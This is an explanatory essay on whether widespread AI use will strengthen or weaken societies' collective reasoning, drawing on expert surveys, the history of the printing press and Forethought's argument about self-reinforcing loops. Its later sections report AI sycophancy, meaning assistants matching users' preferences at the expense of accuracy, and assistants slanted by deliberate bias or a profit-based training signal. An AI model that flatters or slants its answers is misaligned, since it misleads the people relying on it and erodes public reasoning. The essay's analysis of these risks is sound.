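# Will AI adoption bring a renaissance or a decline in collective thinking?

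## The two futures and the terms used to describe them

Between 2022 and 2026, software that can write, summarise, translate and answer questions went from a novelty to an everyday tool for a large part of humanity. Most of it uses large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. People use them to look up facts, do homework, draft reports and inform decisions. Informed people disagree about whether a civilisation that works this way will think better or worse over the coming decades, and the evidence so far does not settle the question.

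This report concerns a society's *collective epistemics*, meaning how well the society as a whole forms accurate beliefs, reasons, and corrects its errors. A country that notices within two years that a popular operation doesn't help patients has better collective epistemics than one that takes twenty, even if their surgeons are equally clever. A *renaissance* would be a lasting, self-sustaining improvement in collective epistemics and in the variety and quality of culture. A *decline* would be a lasting deterioration in which low-quality output and weaker human judgement reinforce each other. Because both definitions require a lasting change, one year of remarkable discoveries would not be a renaissance if the people and institutions behind them were wearing out. Nor would a bad year of fabricated news count as a decline if readers learned from it.

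### How far AI has spread, and what experts expect

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to company figures noted in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion total users in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese edition of its conference recap. OpenAI also wrote there that it believes AI can help bring about a new renaissance of creation and discovery. This use of "renaissance" is looser than the definition above, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim. By early December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide, and more than 100 million of them paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg story.

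Google's rival app, Gemini, has passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That total excludes AI Mode, the chatbot-style part of Google's search engine, which has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*. Adding these numbers together would not give the total number of users, because many people use several of the products and the companies count over different periods. We can also learn little from them about how deeply people use the products, because a weekly user may have asked for one recipe or drafted a whole thesis.

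In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report what experts expected from AI adoption. Their survey, for the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. They invited more than 4,000 people, including AI executives and critics, academics, officials and civil-society workers. About half of the invitees came from the centre's earlier studies, and any invitee could pass the link on. At least one question was answered by 386 people. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this within ten to twenty. By then, 56% thought, AI would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. While 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient,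 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. On whether most people would like the result, 31% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% expected the opposite, and 33% expected an equal amount of each. In their essays, the respondents worried most about the loss of human agency, and they also feared that personalised, flattering synthetic content would weaken people's shared sense of reality. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe the people who replied, not experts in general. The published multiple-choice questions also did not cover whether societies would reason better or worse, which is a separate issue from whether people will be content.

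### A claim about tap water

Suppose a woman reads a post claiming that her town's tap water contains twice the legal limit of lead, and she asks an AI assistant about it. In the good future, the assistant finds the water company's test results and links to them. The post rests on a single sample from one old building. The company's results have a four-month gap, so a brief rise in spring remains possible. She opens the table, sees that the numbers match the assistant's, and replies to the post with the link. This takes her five minutes. Ten years earlier it would have taken an afternoon, and she very probably would not have bothered. Because residents now read its tables, the water company fills the gap in its results.

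In the bad future, she asks the same question and gets an equally fluent answer. The assistant has drawn on a dozen web pages, most of which other programs generated from the original post. The local reporter who used to sit through the water board's meetings has left journalism. The company still publishes its results, but in a format that nobody opens. She repeats the answer online, adding another page derived from the original post.

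Those pages are *slop*, cheap AI-generated material that looks competent but has little accuracy, thought or value. Useful machine writing, such as a correct translation of a medicine leaflet, is not slop, however little it cost to produce. The town has lost part of its *knowledge commons*, the shared, openly available stock of knowledge to which many people contribute. A free encyclopedia is the familiar example, and the reporter's archive of articles, if anyone could read it, was a small local one. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar have modelled the extreme case, a *knowledge collapse* in which the stock of general knowledge falls to zero in the long run.

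Her reply also contributes to a *self-reinforcing loop*, a process in which a change makes further change in the same direction more likely. False pages lead to wrong answers, and people who repeat the wrong answers create more false pages. The good future has a loop too, because residents who read the tables give the company a reason to improve them. So the two futures could become very different even if they start out similar, and a small early difference in habits might matter more than it seems to at the time.

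### A council and a bridge

A town council has to decide whether to repair or replace an old bridge, and two thousand residents write in. In the good future, software sorts the comments and shows that nearly everyone on both sides wants the school bus to keep running during the works, which nobody had noticed. The council's engineer makes her own rough estimate of the cost before looking at the AI system's, sees that the two use different steel prices, and finds the error. The council publishes its cost forecast with its decision and compares the forecast with the bill three years later.

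In the bad future, residents' AI assistants write most of the comments, the council's assistant summarises them, and a consultant's assistant writes the report on the options. The councillors vote on the basis of a one-page digest. The minutes give good reasons for the decision, but when the bridge costs twice as much as planned, nobody in the room can explain where the estimate came from.

Parts of the better future already exist. In a survey essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Epistemic Vigilance*, Erhardt Graeff, who teaches social and computer science at Olin College of Engineering, points to a recent exercise in which residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, worked out a vision for their city. He also cites the large online deliberations that Audrey Tang and Taiwan ran with the discussion platform pol.is. Graeff thinks AI can widen participation when its designers aim for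 collective reasoning instead of automation. His examples show that this is possible, but not that most councils will do it.

The engineer and the consultant differ in their *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Offloading is old and often sensible, as when people use a calculator for long division. Any harm it does appears in *unaided performance*, which is what a person can do without the AI tool. Graeff compares this to satellite navigation, which he thinks has eroded people's ability to find their way with a map. A driver who has lost that ability doesn't notice until the navigation stops working.

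Helen Edwards, a co-founder of the Artificiality Institute, raises the same problem of timing in her essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center. She writes that people may discover their dependence on AI only after they can no longer think without it, and she recommends keeping one's own notes alongside the AI's output as insurance. Dino Osmanagić, who helps to run hackathons (short programming contests) in Linz, Austria, has seen teams use AI in different ways. Some questioned what it produced and checked its assumptions, while others used it for shortcuts and struggled when it invented facts or missed context. He did not attribute the difference to technical skill. These are impressions from people close to the matter, and measuring the effect requires experiments that compare performance with and without the tool.

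The harm from careless offloading depends heavily on *verifiability*, which is how easily and reliably someone can check whether a piece of work is right or good. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, so it hardly matters who or what filled it in. But nobody can check a forecast of what a new bridge will do to shop rents by 2040 until that year, and by then many other causes will have affected the rents.

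*Homogenisation* is a fall in the variety of ideas, styles or topics across many people's work, even if each piece improves. It is harder to spot because no single piece of work reveals it. If thirty best men ask the same assistant for help, each may give a better wedding speech than he could have written alone, but the thirty speeches may be nearly the same. This does no damage at weddings, but it would in a search for new drugs, where much depends on teams trying different things.

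### Better reports, weaker analysts, worse decisions

People who argue about AI and thinking often fail to distinguish between the quality of what the AI produces, the skill of the individuals who use it, and the performance of the whole society. One of these can improve while another gets worse, as an invented numerical example shows.

Suppose the council employs eleven analysts to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given hillside will slip within ten years, and follows the majority. Each analyst, working alone, is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time, because six or more analysts seldom go wrong on the same hillside. (The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general principle in 1785.) Now suppose all eleven adopt the same AI assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and pass on its answers. Each analyst's report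 is more reliable than before, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 80% of the time, down from 92%.

Suppose also that after some years without practice the analysts' unaided accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. If the council then withdraws the assistant, the majority of its eleven independent analysts will be correct only about 75% of the time, down from the original 92%.

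The example overstates the group's accuracy, since real analysts read the same textbooks and make many of the same errors. Still, to improve the council's decisions the assistant has to beat the group's 92%, and comparing it with a single analyst would not show whether it does. An assistant that was right 97% of the time would leave the council better off even if the analysts lost their skills, at least while it stayed available, though the council would still need someone able to recognise the 3% of answers that were wrong. Alternatively, the analysts could write down their own answers before consulting the assistant, which would keep them in practice and preserve some of the independence that made the majority reliable.

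An anonymous computer scientist who responded to Anderson and Rainie predicted that "Each individual will continue to make the myopic choice to rely on AI" and added that this may end badly. In the example, the choice need not be myopic. An analyst who goes from 70% to 80% has done what a conscientious employee should do, but the council bears the loss and may be unable to see it.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

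Even if a society reasoned only somewhat worse for thirty years and then recovered, the decline could do lasting harm through the decisions made in the meantime. During those decades, governments are likely to settle questions about AI itself that their successors may find hard to reopen, such as how much authority automated systems should have in courts and armies, or who may own the most capable ones. John Smart, another of the experts in the survey, expects AI systems eventually to claim consciousness and people to grant them rights. A parliament that mistakenly granted or refused such rights could not easily correct the error. By the time societies make these choices, AI will have strengthened or weakened the reasoning they use to make them.

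Early effects would matter most if they compound, as the research organisation Forethought argues in its account of two possible worlds. Salman Khatani, a futurist in Karachi who also answered Anderson and Rainie, guesses that societies have perhaps five to ten years to establish new practices before AI's role becomes too entrenched to reshape. The public's reasoning may not decide the outcome, because ministries, courts and a few companies will make many of the important choices. Their reasoning could improve while everyone else's gets worse, or the reverse.

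The whole world need not follow one path. A country might have better science and worse elections in the same decade, particularly if checking AI's work is easy for its scientists but hard for its voters. Some people may also benefit more than others. One foreign-policy expert in the survey thought that perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's population would gain power from AI and the rest would be marginalized. Avi Bar-Zeev, a pioneer of spatial computing, expects people to divide into those who build their lives around AI, those who resist it, and pragmatic late adopters. Trust Matsilele, who teaches journalism at Birmingham City University, doubts that AI will play a significant role globally, because so many people lack digital skills and access. That prediction looks too strong, since more than a billion people already use ChatGPT every week, although about six in seven people are not among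 them.

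## The printing press and the European Renaissance

The cost of spreading words collapsed once before in Europe, after Johannes Gutenberg set up the continent's first press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Writers who are hopeful about AI point to the Scientific Revolution that followed, while fearful ones point to a century of religious war.

The Renaissance, the revival of ancient Greek and Roman learning and art, began in Italy in the 1300s, before Europe had the printing press. Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, explains how it led to the press in her book *Inventing the Renaissance* (2025) and in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. The poet Petrarch, who had lost many friends to the Black Death, blamed Italy's misery on selfish rulers and proposed to raise better ones by educating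 them with the books Cicero had read. Patrons paid for manuscript hunts and libraries. By the 1410s, demand for books was so high that inventors were looking for cheaper ways to make them, and Gutenberg found one. Meanwhile, the princes who grew up among the new libraries fought bigger wars than anyone before them. According to the interviewer's summary of Palmer's book, European life expectancy fell from 35 years in the medieval period to 18 in the Renaissance. Many people at the time thought they were still living in a dark age.

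### Cheaper copies and more readers

Before Gutenberg, copying out a Bible took one man about a year, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), lecture slides from Boston University. A scribe's hundredth copy took as much work as the first. A printer paid a large sum, F, once to set the type, and then c per copy for paper, ink and labour. Each copy in a run of n therefore cost F/n + c, which falls towards c as the run gets longer. Palmer estimates that printing produced about 300 copies for the price of one.

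The same problem ruined the first printers, who had to find 300 buyers for a run of 300 copies. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* recounts that Gutenberg lost his workshop in 1455 to a lawsuit by his financier, Johann Fust, and Palmer says that Gutenberg's apprentices went bankrupt too. In her account, printing began to be profitable only after printers moved to Venice, where they could give ten Bibles to each of thirty ships' captains sailing to different cities. Printers later swapped stock at book fairs. They were not making money until the 1490s, about forty years after the invention of the press.

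Book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, as the economist Jeremiah Dittmar notes in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the whole of the 1300s. Printers made 12.5 million between 1454 and 1500 and 217 million in the next century, according to *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI and centralisation.

Thomas Platter, a penniless wanderer who eventually became a printer and professor, remembered how scarce books were at a school he attended in the early 1500s. Nine teachers lectured at the same hour in the same room, and nobody had a printed book, so a teacher had to dictate the text before he could explain it.

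Palmer's example of a growing readership is Lucretius, the Roman poet who described a world made of atoms. When a book-hunter rediscovered his poem in the early 1400s, she says, about two dozen people could read its difficult Latin. By 1600 there were 30 printed editions and 30,000 possible readers, and notes in the margins explained the hard words so that a medical student could follow the poem. Her figure of 30,000 is 1,000 per edition, so it is probably an estimate of copies, and nobody knows how many owners read the poem. Even so, the increase is enormous, and the new readers included people who wanted to test what they read.

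### Errors, corrections and pirates

Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) makes the best-known case that print improved knowledge. Its central idea is *typographical fixity*, the power of print to keep a text the same across copies and over time. *The Unacknowledged Revolution* (Duffy, 2000) describes Eisenstein's book as a work of synthesis that concentrates on 1460 to 1480, when presses went from rare to common.

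When scribes copied a table of star positions by hand, each added a few errors to those already there, so the tenth copy in a chain was worse than the first. Two astronomers in different cities could not easily tell whether they disagreed about the sky or had copies with different errors. Printing gave hundreds of astronomers the same figures, including the same mistakes. If one of them wrote to the printer that a number on page 40 was wrong, everyone could find that number in their own copy, and the next edition could correct it. Eisenstein thought this helped to explain why astronomy, maps, chronologies and law codes all overtook their ancient models before 1600. In a passage that the blog A Working Library reproduces, she calls the fixity of printed text "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

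The historian Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less dependable than this. No two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio are identical, according to a passage from Johns in LibraryCat's *The Nature of the Book*. Authors accused pirate printers of corrupting texts as well as stealing them. A reader could not assume that a book matched its title page. In a review of a later book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, Johns (2006) describes the view he shares with other revisionists, that communities achieved uniformity and wide access by using the press, which did not guarantee either.

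The disagreement matters for AI because Eisenstein's view implies that a society gets much of the benefit by adopting the technology, while Johns's implies that adoption brings only an opportunity and people have to build the rest. Some fixity did come early, which supports Eisenstein. Lists of errata, which make little sense in a manuscript, were appearing in printed books by the early 1500s. But according to the Boston University slides, China had movable type from around the year 1000, more than four centuries before Gutenberg, and no comparable upheaval followed. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese printers needed thousands of characters and already had cheap woodblocks. On balance the evidence leans towards Johns, particularly for the sciences, where the gains that people now credit to print came mostly after 1600.

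### Presses and the growth of cities

Nobody can directly measure whether Europeans reasoned better in 1600 than in 1500. Dittmar measured city growth instead. Deaths outnumbered births in towns at the time, so cities grew only by attracting migrants, who came mainly for wages and trade. He identified 205 cities where printers had set up presses by 1500 and, where population records survive, compared their growth with that of cities without presses. The printing cities grew 20 percentage points more on average between 1500 and 1600, although they had not grown significantly faster in the century before. The gap remained about as large when he controlled for city size, ports, rivers, universities, capitals and the security of property.

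Printers might still have picked cities that were about to grow quickly. To account for this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a city got a press but should not otherwise affect its growth. The recipe for casting type was a trade secret among men who had trained in Mainz or learned from those who had, so nearby cities tended to get presses first. Distance from Mainz predicted city growth only after printing spread. Dittmar found no significant effect when he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg.

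This method gives a growth advantage of 78 percentage points, which would mean that printing accounted for 68% of European city growth in the century, compared with 18% under the simpler method. The larger estimate is very imprecise, because its standard error is half its size, and the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the population. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

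Most of the gain came from ports. Ports with presses grew much faster than ports without them, though that comparison rests on only 45 cities. Among inland cities the advantage was small and could have been chance. Dittmar attributes the difference to printers selling merchants hundreds of manuals they needed on arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping, starting with a textbook from Treviso in 1478. The content of these manuals was highly verifiable, since a merchant who learned a wrong rule for converting currencies would probably find out when he next settled his accounts.

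The study is limited as evidence about thinking, because a city can grow rich without getting better at noticing its errors. Economists have also found no effect of printing on the productivity of whole economies. In the simple averages, the printing cities' lead had shrunk to 7 percentage points by 1800, although it persisted once Dittmar added his controls.

### Pamphlets and a manual for witch-hunters

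Pamphlets were quicker to print than books and harder to seize. Palmer says that in the 1490s the Florentine preacher Savonarola's pamphlets took months to get beyond the neighbouring cities, and his opponents crushed his movement. Martin Luther, who became the first best-selling author, published his attack on the Church in Wittenberg in 1517, and a London edition was out seventeen days later.

Historians widely hold that the Reformation could not have spread as it did without the press, but this does not mean that the press caused the wars that followed. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30% of their people, and the output of German presses fell by roughly 80%. Dittmar suggests that the religious conflict that print had helped to promote may have cancelled out print's economic benefits in Germany and the Netherlands. Protestant presses had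 also concentrated on propaganda, which did not teach commercial skills such as bookkeeping.

Print also helped to spread the persecution of witches. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was centuries old, but a newer theory held that they belonged to a satanic conspiracy against Christian society. In 1487 a friar named Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook that taught magistrates this theory and told them how to investigate, interrogate and convict. Church authorities had obstructed Kramer's witch-hunts, but the printed book let him reach the city courts directly. It included a papal bull and an endorsement from a university's theologians.

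*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker and Pfaff, 2024) tracked when each of 553 cities held its first witch trial between 1400 and 1650. The odds of a first trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued 2.8 editions of the witch-hunting manual *Malleus Maleficarum* in the previous ten years than when they had issued the average of 1.1. Cities were also more likely to start holding trials if their neighbours had held them or if they had many trading partners.

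The design is weaker than Dittmar's. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 30% could include the effect of anything else changing across Central Europe at the time. Cities close to where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials. Printers may also have reprinted it because persecution was already popular, though only five of the nine cities that printed it ever held a trial. Direct records are better evidence of the book's influence. Nuremberg's council was consulting the *Malleus* by 1489 when weighing charges against residents, and in the 1580s the authorities in Trier used it to justify and conduct trials.

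Printing preserved Kramer's errors as faithfully as it preserved star tables. An astronomer who doubted a table could check it against the sky, but a magistrate who doubted the *Malleus* could follow its advice to use torture and get a confession that seemed to confirm it. Each trial added to the apparent evidence, which encouraged more trials in other towns.

### How long the repairs took

Within decades of the printing press's invention, people were complaining that there were too many books. Hieronimo Squarciafico, a Venetian editor of the 1400s, valued the press for preserving knowledge but feared that an abundance of books encouraged shallow reading, according to FARSIGHT's *Too Much Information*. Johns, following McKitterick, writes that people in the 1500s and 1600s worried about multiplying errors and overload, and that scholars tried to relieve this anxiety by compiling huge "universal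 libraries".

A deeper repair changed how scholars earned credit. Leonardo da Vinci wrote his notes in mirror script, and the architect Brunelleschi burned his plans for Florence's cathedral dome so that nobody could match it. In the early 1600s the English philosopher Francis Bacon argued that discoverers should publish and build on one another's work. A group of English scholars founded the Royal Society in 1660 and put this into practice. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of reading notes on Johns's book, describes their methods. The Society kept a register in which members could enter a finding with its discoverer's name and date, which made publishing safer than secrecy. One or two fellows would "peruse" a new book and report back, and the others relied on their judgement. The Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, ran a journal, *Philosophical Transactions*. Historians arguing over who had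 invented printing began using footnotes and citations to support their claims.

Palmer describes how, after the trial of Galileo in 1633, inquisitors in Rome decided that they had to repeat the experiments in the books they judged. She jokes that they invented peer review by accident. Journals did not routinely ask outside experts to assess papers before printing them until much later.

| Development | Date | Years after Gutenberg's press |
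|---|---|---|
| Printing becomes profitable | 1490s | about 40 |
| *Philosophical Transactions* begins | 1665 | about 215 |
| A Royal Society committee starts voting on papers | 1752 | about 300 |
| The Society starts using written referees' reports | 1830s | about 380 |
| The journal *Nature* requires outside review of every paper | 1973 | about 520 |

These repairs mainly served scholars. A villager with a pamphlet about witches in 1620 had no journal or referee to turn to.

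### Plato and the argument from false alarms

Alarm about new media is older than print. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers writing to a king as an aid to memory. The king answers that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a text cannot answer questions, because it only repeats the same words.

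Palmer draws an encouraging lesson from this kind of history in *We are an information revolution species* (2023), an essay for a collection on Microsoft's website. She writes that people have feared more plausible fake news for twenty generations and have learned each time to see through it. But she thinks policy will decide whether AI goes well or badly. Others often make the cruder argument that earlier alarms were wrong, so this one is too.

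One reason that inference is weak is that the earlier alarms were partly right. Greek and Roman orators memorized long speeches with the "method of loci", in which the speaker imagines placing each item in a building and then walking through it. Hardly anyone can do this now. Unaided memory declined, as Plato's king predicted. Writing was still worth the loss, because a written page stays available and preserves exactly what somebody wrote. Those who warned that print would spread dangerous falsehoods were also right, as the *Malleus* shows.

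The track record is also short. Suppose, generously, that writing, print, radio, television and the internet all turned out well. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating risk from a few trials, divides the number of failures plus one by the number of trials plus two. This gives a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth medium turns out badly. These media differ too much to take that estimate seriously, but even five successes in similar cases would not be very reassuring.

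Reassurance drawn from the history of print also suffers from survivorship bias, because it comes from people whose societies came through and leaves out the victims of the witch courts. Some warnings also prompted remedies, as when worry about information overload led to the universal libraries. A warning that leads people to prevent harm is not a false alarm just because the harm never happens.

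Alarmists in the past usually feared the wrong thing. Palmer cites letters in which inquisitors agreed not to bother banning Lucretius, since only learned people could read him. Officials who raided an illegal bookshop in eighteenth-century France let Voltaire's works pass but were furious about obscure treatises on the Trinity. People who worry about AI today could likewise be right that it carries a serious danger but wrong about what that danger is.

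The most important difference between language models and earlier media such as the printing press is that language models can compose arguments as well as copy them. A printer in 1520 could not print a persuasive falsehood until somebody had written it, so the supply depended on how many people were able and willing to write. AI largely removes that limit. A Working Library adds that language models remix their sources, whereas print preserved them, so the originals may get lost among the variants. This is a little too pessimistic, since the originals still exist and AI can also help readers find and compare them. The outcome depends on whether checking arguments becomes easier as fast as composing them does.

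AI also changes what readers have to do. Someone who bought a printed book still had to follow its argument. Socrates complained that a text cannot answer questions. Because a chatbot can answer them, it is a better teacher than a book, but also a more complete substitute for thinking.

### What carries over to AI

The history of print suggests a mixture of renaissance and decline for the first 150 to 200 years, and a renaissance after that. There is fairly good evidence that the press enriched trading cities, but weaker evidence on how it changed people's reasoning. The press shows that one technology can bring both large gains and large harms for generations. The gains were concentrated where readers could test what they read. We can't use this history to estimate how likely AI is to turn out well, because it is a single case and there is no Europe without the press to compare it with.

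AI may not follow printing's timetable either. ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users in about four years, a tenth of the time printing took to become profitable. If AI moves faster than institutions can adapt, as Forethought fears, a repair that takes two centuries will come too late. But the scientific journal already exists, and AI may speed up the checking.

Control over AI is also more concentrated than control over early printing was. Early printers worked in many small shops, and one in trouble with the Inquisition could set up again in the next town, whereas a few companies make the most popular AI models. *Are you there Grok?* suggests that this could reunite a fractured public, because so many people would get their answers from the same few systems. They would also get the same mistakes, like the eleven analysts who share one assistant. But while a printer in 1550 could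 not correct the copies he had already sold, an AI company can often fix an error for all its users at once, provided that somebody is still able to notice it.

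## Forethought's two worlds: why early effects on reasoning may compound

In *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), Forethought argues that AI could make people much better or much worse at noticing errors, and that a change in either direction may reinforce itself. The article contains no experiments or data, so its argument depends on whether the mechanisms it proposes are real and strong.

### Improvements, accidents and abuse

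Forethought expects improvements mainly because AI can think more cheaply and quickly than people, and because it can give anyone who needs it knowledge that only a few specialists have. A farmer whose sheep have a rare parasite might get an answer that only a handful of vets abroad know. AI could also help indirectly by making people richer, healthier and less busy, which would leave them more attention for public questions.

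In a comment on the article, Oly Sourbut, who helped to run a workshop behind it, shifts the emphasis to checking. He thinks most of the work of collective epistemics is finding out where a claim came from, what it depends on, and what the best arguments for and against it are. He expects AI to help more by doing a huge amount of this clerical checking than by offering insights. This fits the tap-water example, where the woman needed the water company's table rather than a clever idea.

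AI could also make reasoning harder without anyone intending it. Technology may change the world faster than people can follow, even with good tools. As machines write and pass on more of what people read, catchy ideas may crowd out true ones more quickly. When claims are hard to check, AI can multiply plausible errors without helping anyone find them. People may stick with a mediocre tool because it came first and they trust it, or hand over so much of their thinking to AI that they lose the ability to do it themselves.

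Sourbut adds that fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. When people realise they can't tell what is real, they may stop trying and fall back on loyalty to their own group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a similar state "epistemic learned helplessness".

Deliberate abuse has a long history, and Forethought cites Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the tobacco lobby. With AI, such actors could write propaganda for each reader, slip a slight bias into an assistant that millions of people talk to every day, or bury an awkward fact under hundreds of readable reports about something else. They could also monitor private messages so closely that people become afraid to think aloud. If most people see the world through a few AI systems, altering those systems is easier than winning over thousands of editors and teachers. An assistant might also become biased without anyone intending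 it, for example if a company used its own profits as a training signal.

### Tools for tracking what to trust

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools that could push in the good direction. One of them, *provenance tracing*, would break documents into single claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and warn readers when sources merely cite one another. In the tap-water story, it would show that a dozen web pages all rest on one sample from one old building. The tool is most useful once it covers a lot of text, which makes it hard to start. Language models also make mistakes, and these accumulate when a program applies a model repeatedly along a chain of sources.

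*Reliability tracking* would give public figures a track record. A program would collect a person's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources or later events. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. It expects more trouble from lawsuits and from unreliable people who attack their ratings or set up rival ones.

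*Rhetoric highlighting* would mark loaded language, selective quotation, and citations that don't support the sentence they follow. Forethought estimates the cost for someone reading 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page. If the software calls a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) each time, an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, too much for most people to pay all day. But a publisher would pay only once per page. Each page takes 100,000 tokens, which by the same estimate costs between three cents and about ten dollars, a trivial amount for an article with 10,000 readers.

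Another proposal is to extend Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X if readers across the political spectrum find the correction helpful. Bots already write some of these notes, though people still approve them. Forethought also wants public tests of AI systems' honesty. A tester might ask the same question twice, changing only the company or ideology, and see whether the answer changes. The 2026 article also proposes cheap forecasts as good as those of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events. Before voting on the bridge, the council could ask how likely each option is to go over budget.

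Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence, since few people will look up track records themselves. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a lie and loses 50 if journalists expose it. Lying helps the politician, on average, if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A tool that raises the chance from 10% to 30% makes honesty the better strategy, even if hardly any voters use it. But in a country where everyone expects politicians to lie, a politician might lose only 12 points when exposed. Lying would then help unless the chance of exposure was above 83%, so the same tool wouldn't deter it. Forethought describes these two situations as high-honesty and low-honesty equilibria, by analogy with countries where corruption is rare or routine.

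### The two worlds

In Forethought's better world, people basically understand what is going on around them. They still can't predict the future perfectly, and some have better tools than others, but claims take little effort to check, and the public is hard to deceive. Knowledge that used to stay within specialist communities reaches whoever can use it. Governments make subtler decisions, much faster than they do today.

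In the worse world, persuasive, low-quality material is everywhere, and people retreat into bubbles that their AI systems maintain. These bubbles are more complete than today's, so people rarely encounter outside opinions. Companies and countries with a lot of computing power can easily distract the public from anything inconvenient. But their own AI systems learn from the same low-quality material, and eventually even the manipulators are misinformed. Forethought mentions an alternative in which elites keep good information for themselves and deliberately leave everyone else confused. It is unsure which outcome is more likely or more worrying.

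### The compounding argument

Forethought thinks it "decently likely" that collective epistemics will become much better or much worse than they have ever been. Its reasoning comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. People who reason well and have good information find it easier to choose good reasoning tools, and people who reason badly find it harder.
2. Developers train new AI models partly on what older models wrote, so accuracy and error both carry over.
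3. The behaviour of early AI systems shapes what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell.
4. Improving or degrading a society's reasoning used to take constant human effort, which limited both. AI can supply that effort cheaply.
5. People and institutions adapt at human speed, while AI changes their surroundings much faster.
6. Societies are far from both the best and the worst level of reasoning they could reach.

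Therefore, an early push in either direction could carry a society a long way before anything stops it.

Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the loops are stronger than the forces that oppose them. Suppose a society starts one point above its usual standard of reasoning. Each year the loops add 20% to this lead, while complacency and cleverer liars take away 15%. The lead grows by 5% a year and exceeds four points after thirty years. If the opposing forces take away 25% instead, the lead shrinks to about a fifth of a point over the same period. The same arithmetic applies to a society that starts one point below. Nobody has measured either rate, so the argument shows that extreme outcomes are possible but not that they are likely.

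*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) presents a formal model that combines cognitive offloading with model collapse, the deterioration of AI models trained on AI output. In the model, the same feedback structure can produce improvement, a stable balance or degeneration, depending on how heavily people rely on AI. If that is right, a society on a bad path could change course by relying on AI less, and its starting direction would matter less than Forethought thinks.

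### How well the premises hold up

Forethought's historical evidence that good and bad reasoning each reinforce themselves is thin. It cites only cases where this happened, such as the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment for good reasoning, and cults that make members cut off sceptical friends and relatives for bad. It leaves out the many frauds and fads that collapsed when people saw through them. People can also rely on the judgement of others. Few car buyers could interpret a crash test, but they can read a safety rating, so a poor reasoner may still end up with a good tool. Forethought's premise is most convincing for tools whose quality is hard to verify, such as an assistant that gives political advice, because a user may never find out that the advice was bad.

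The training loop also depends on how easily claims can be checked. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how an AI system might report news that other AI systems then take in and spread. An error repeated this way could come to look well supported. Developers can filter their data, and in mathematics and programming they can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. A false claim about how a subsidy affected farm wages is much harder to filter out, because somebody has to know that it is false.

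The premise about demand looks like the weakest of the six. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems often show *sycophancy*, matching a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. If people get used to this, a company with a blunter assistant may struggle to sell it. But people do try new products. Google's Gemini app grew quickly even though ChatGPT was already well established. Nobody knows whether users would adjust their expectations about honesty as readily as they switch apps.

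Cheap AI labour is a more serious matter. A propaganda ministry used to need thousands of writers, censors and informers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, and AI could replace many of them. AI could also keep maintaining a reference work when things are going well, which is when volunteers tend to relax. Forethought's companion article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, adds that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. However, cheap labour also helps whoever is pushing back. If a ministry issued ten times as many misleading statements, a newspaper could check all of them. The result would depend on who had more computing power, which will often be the ministry, and on whether lying or checking was easier in that case.

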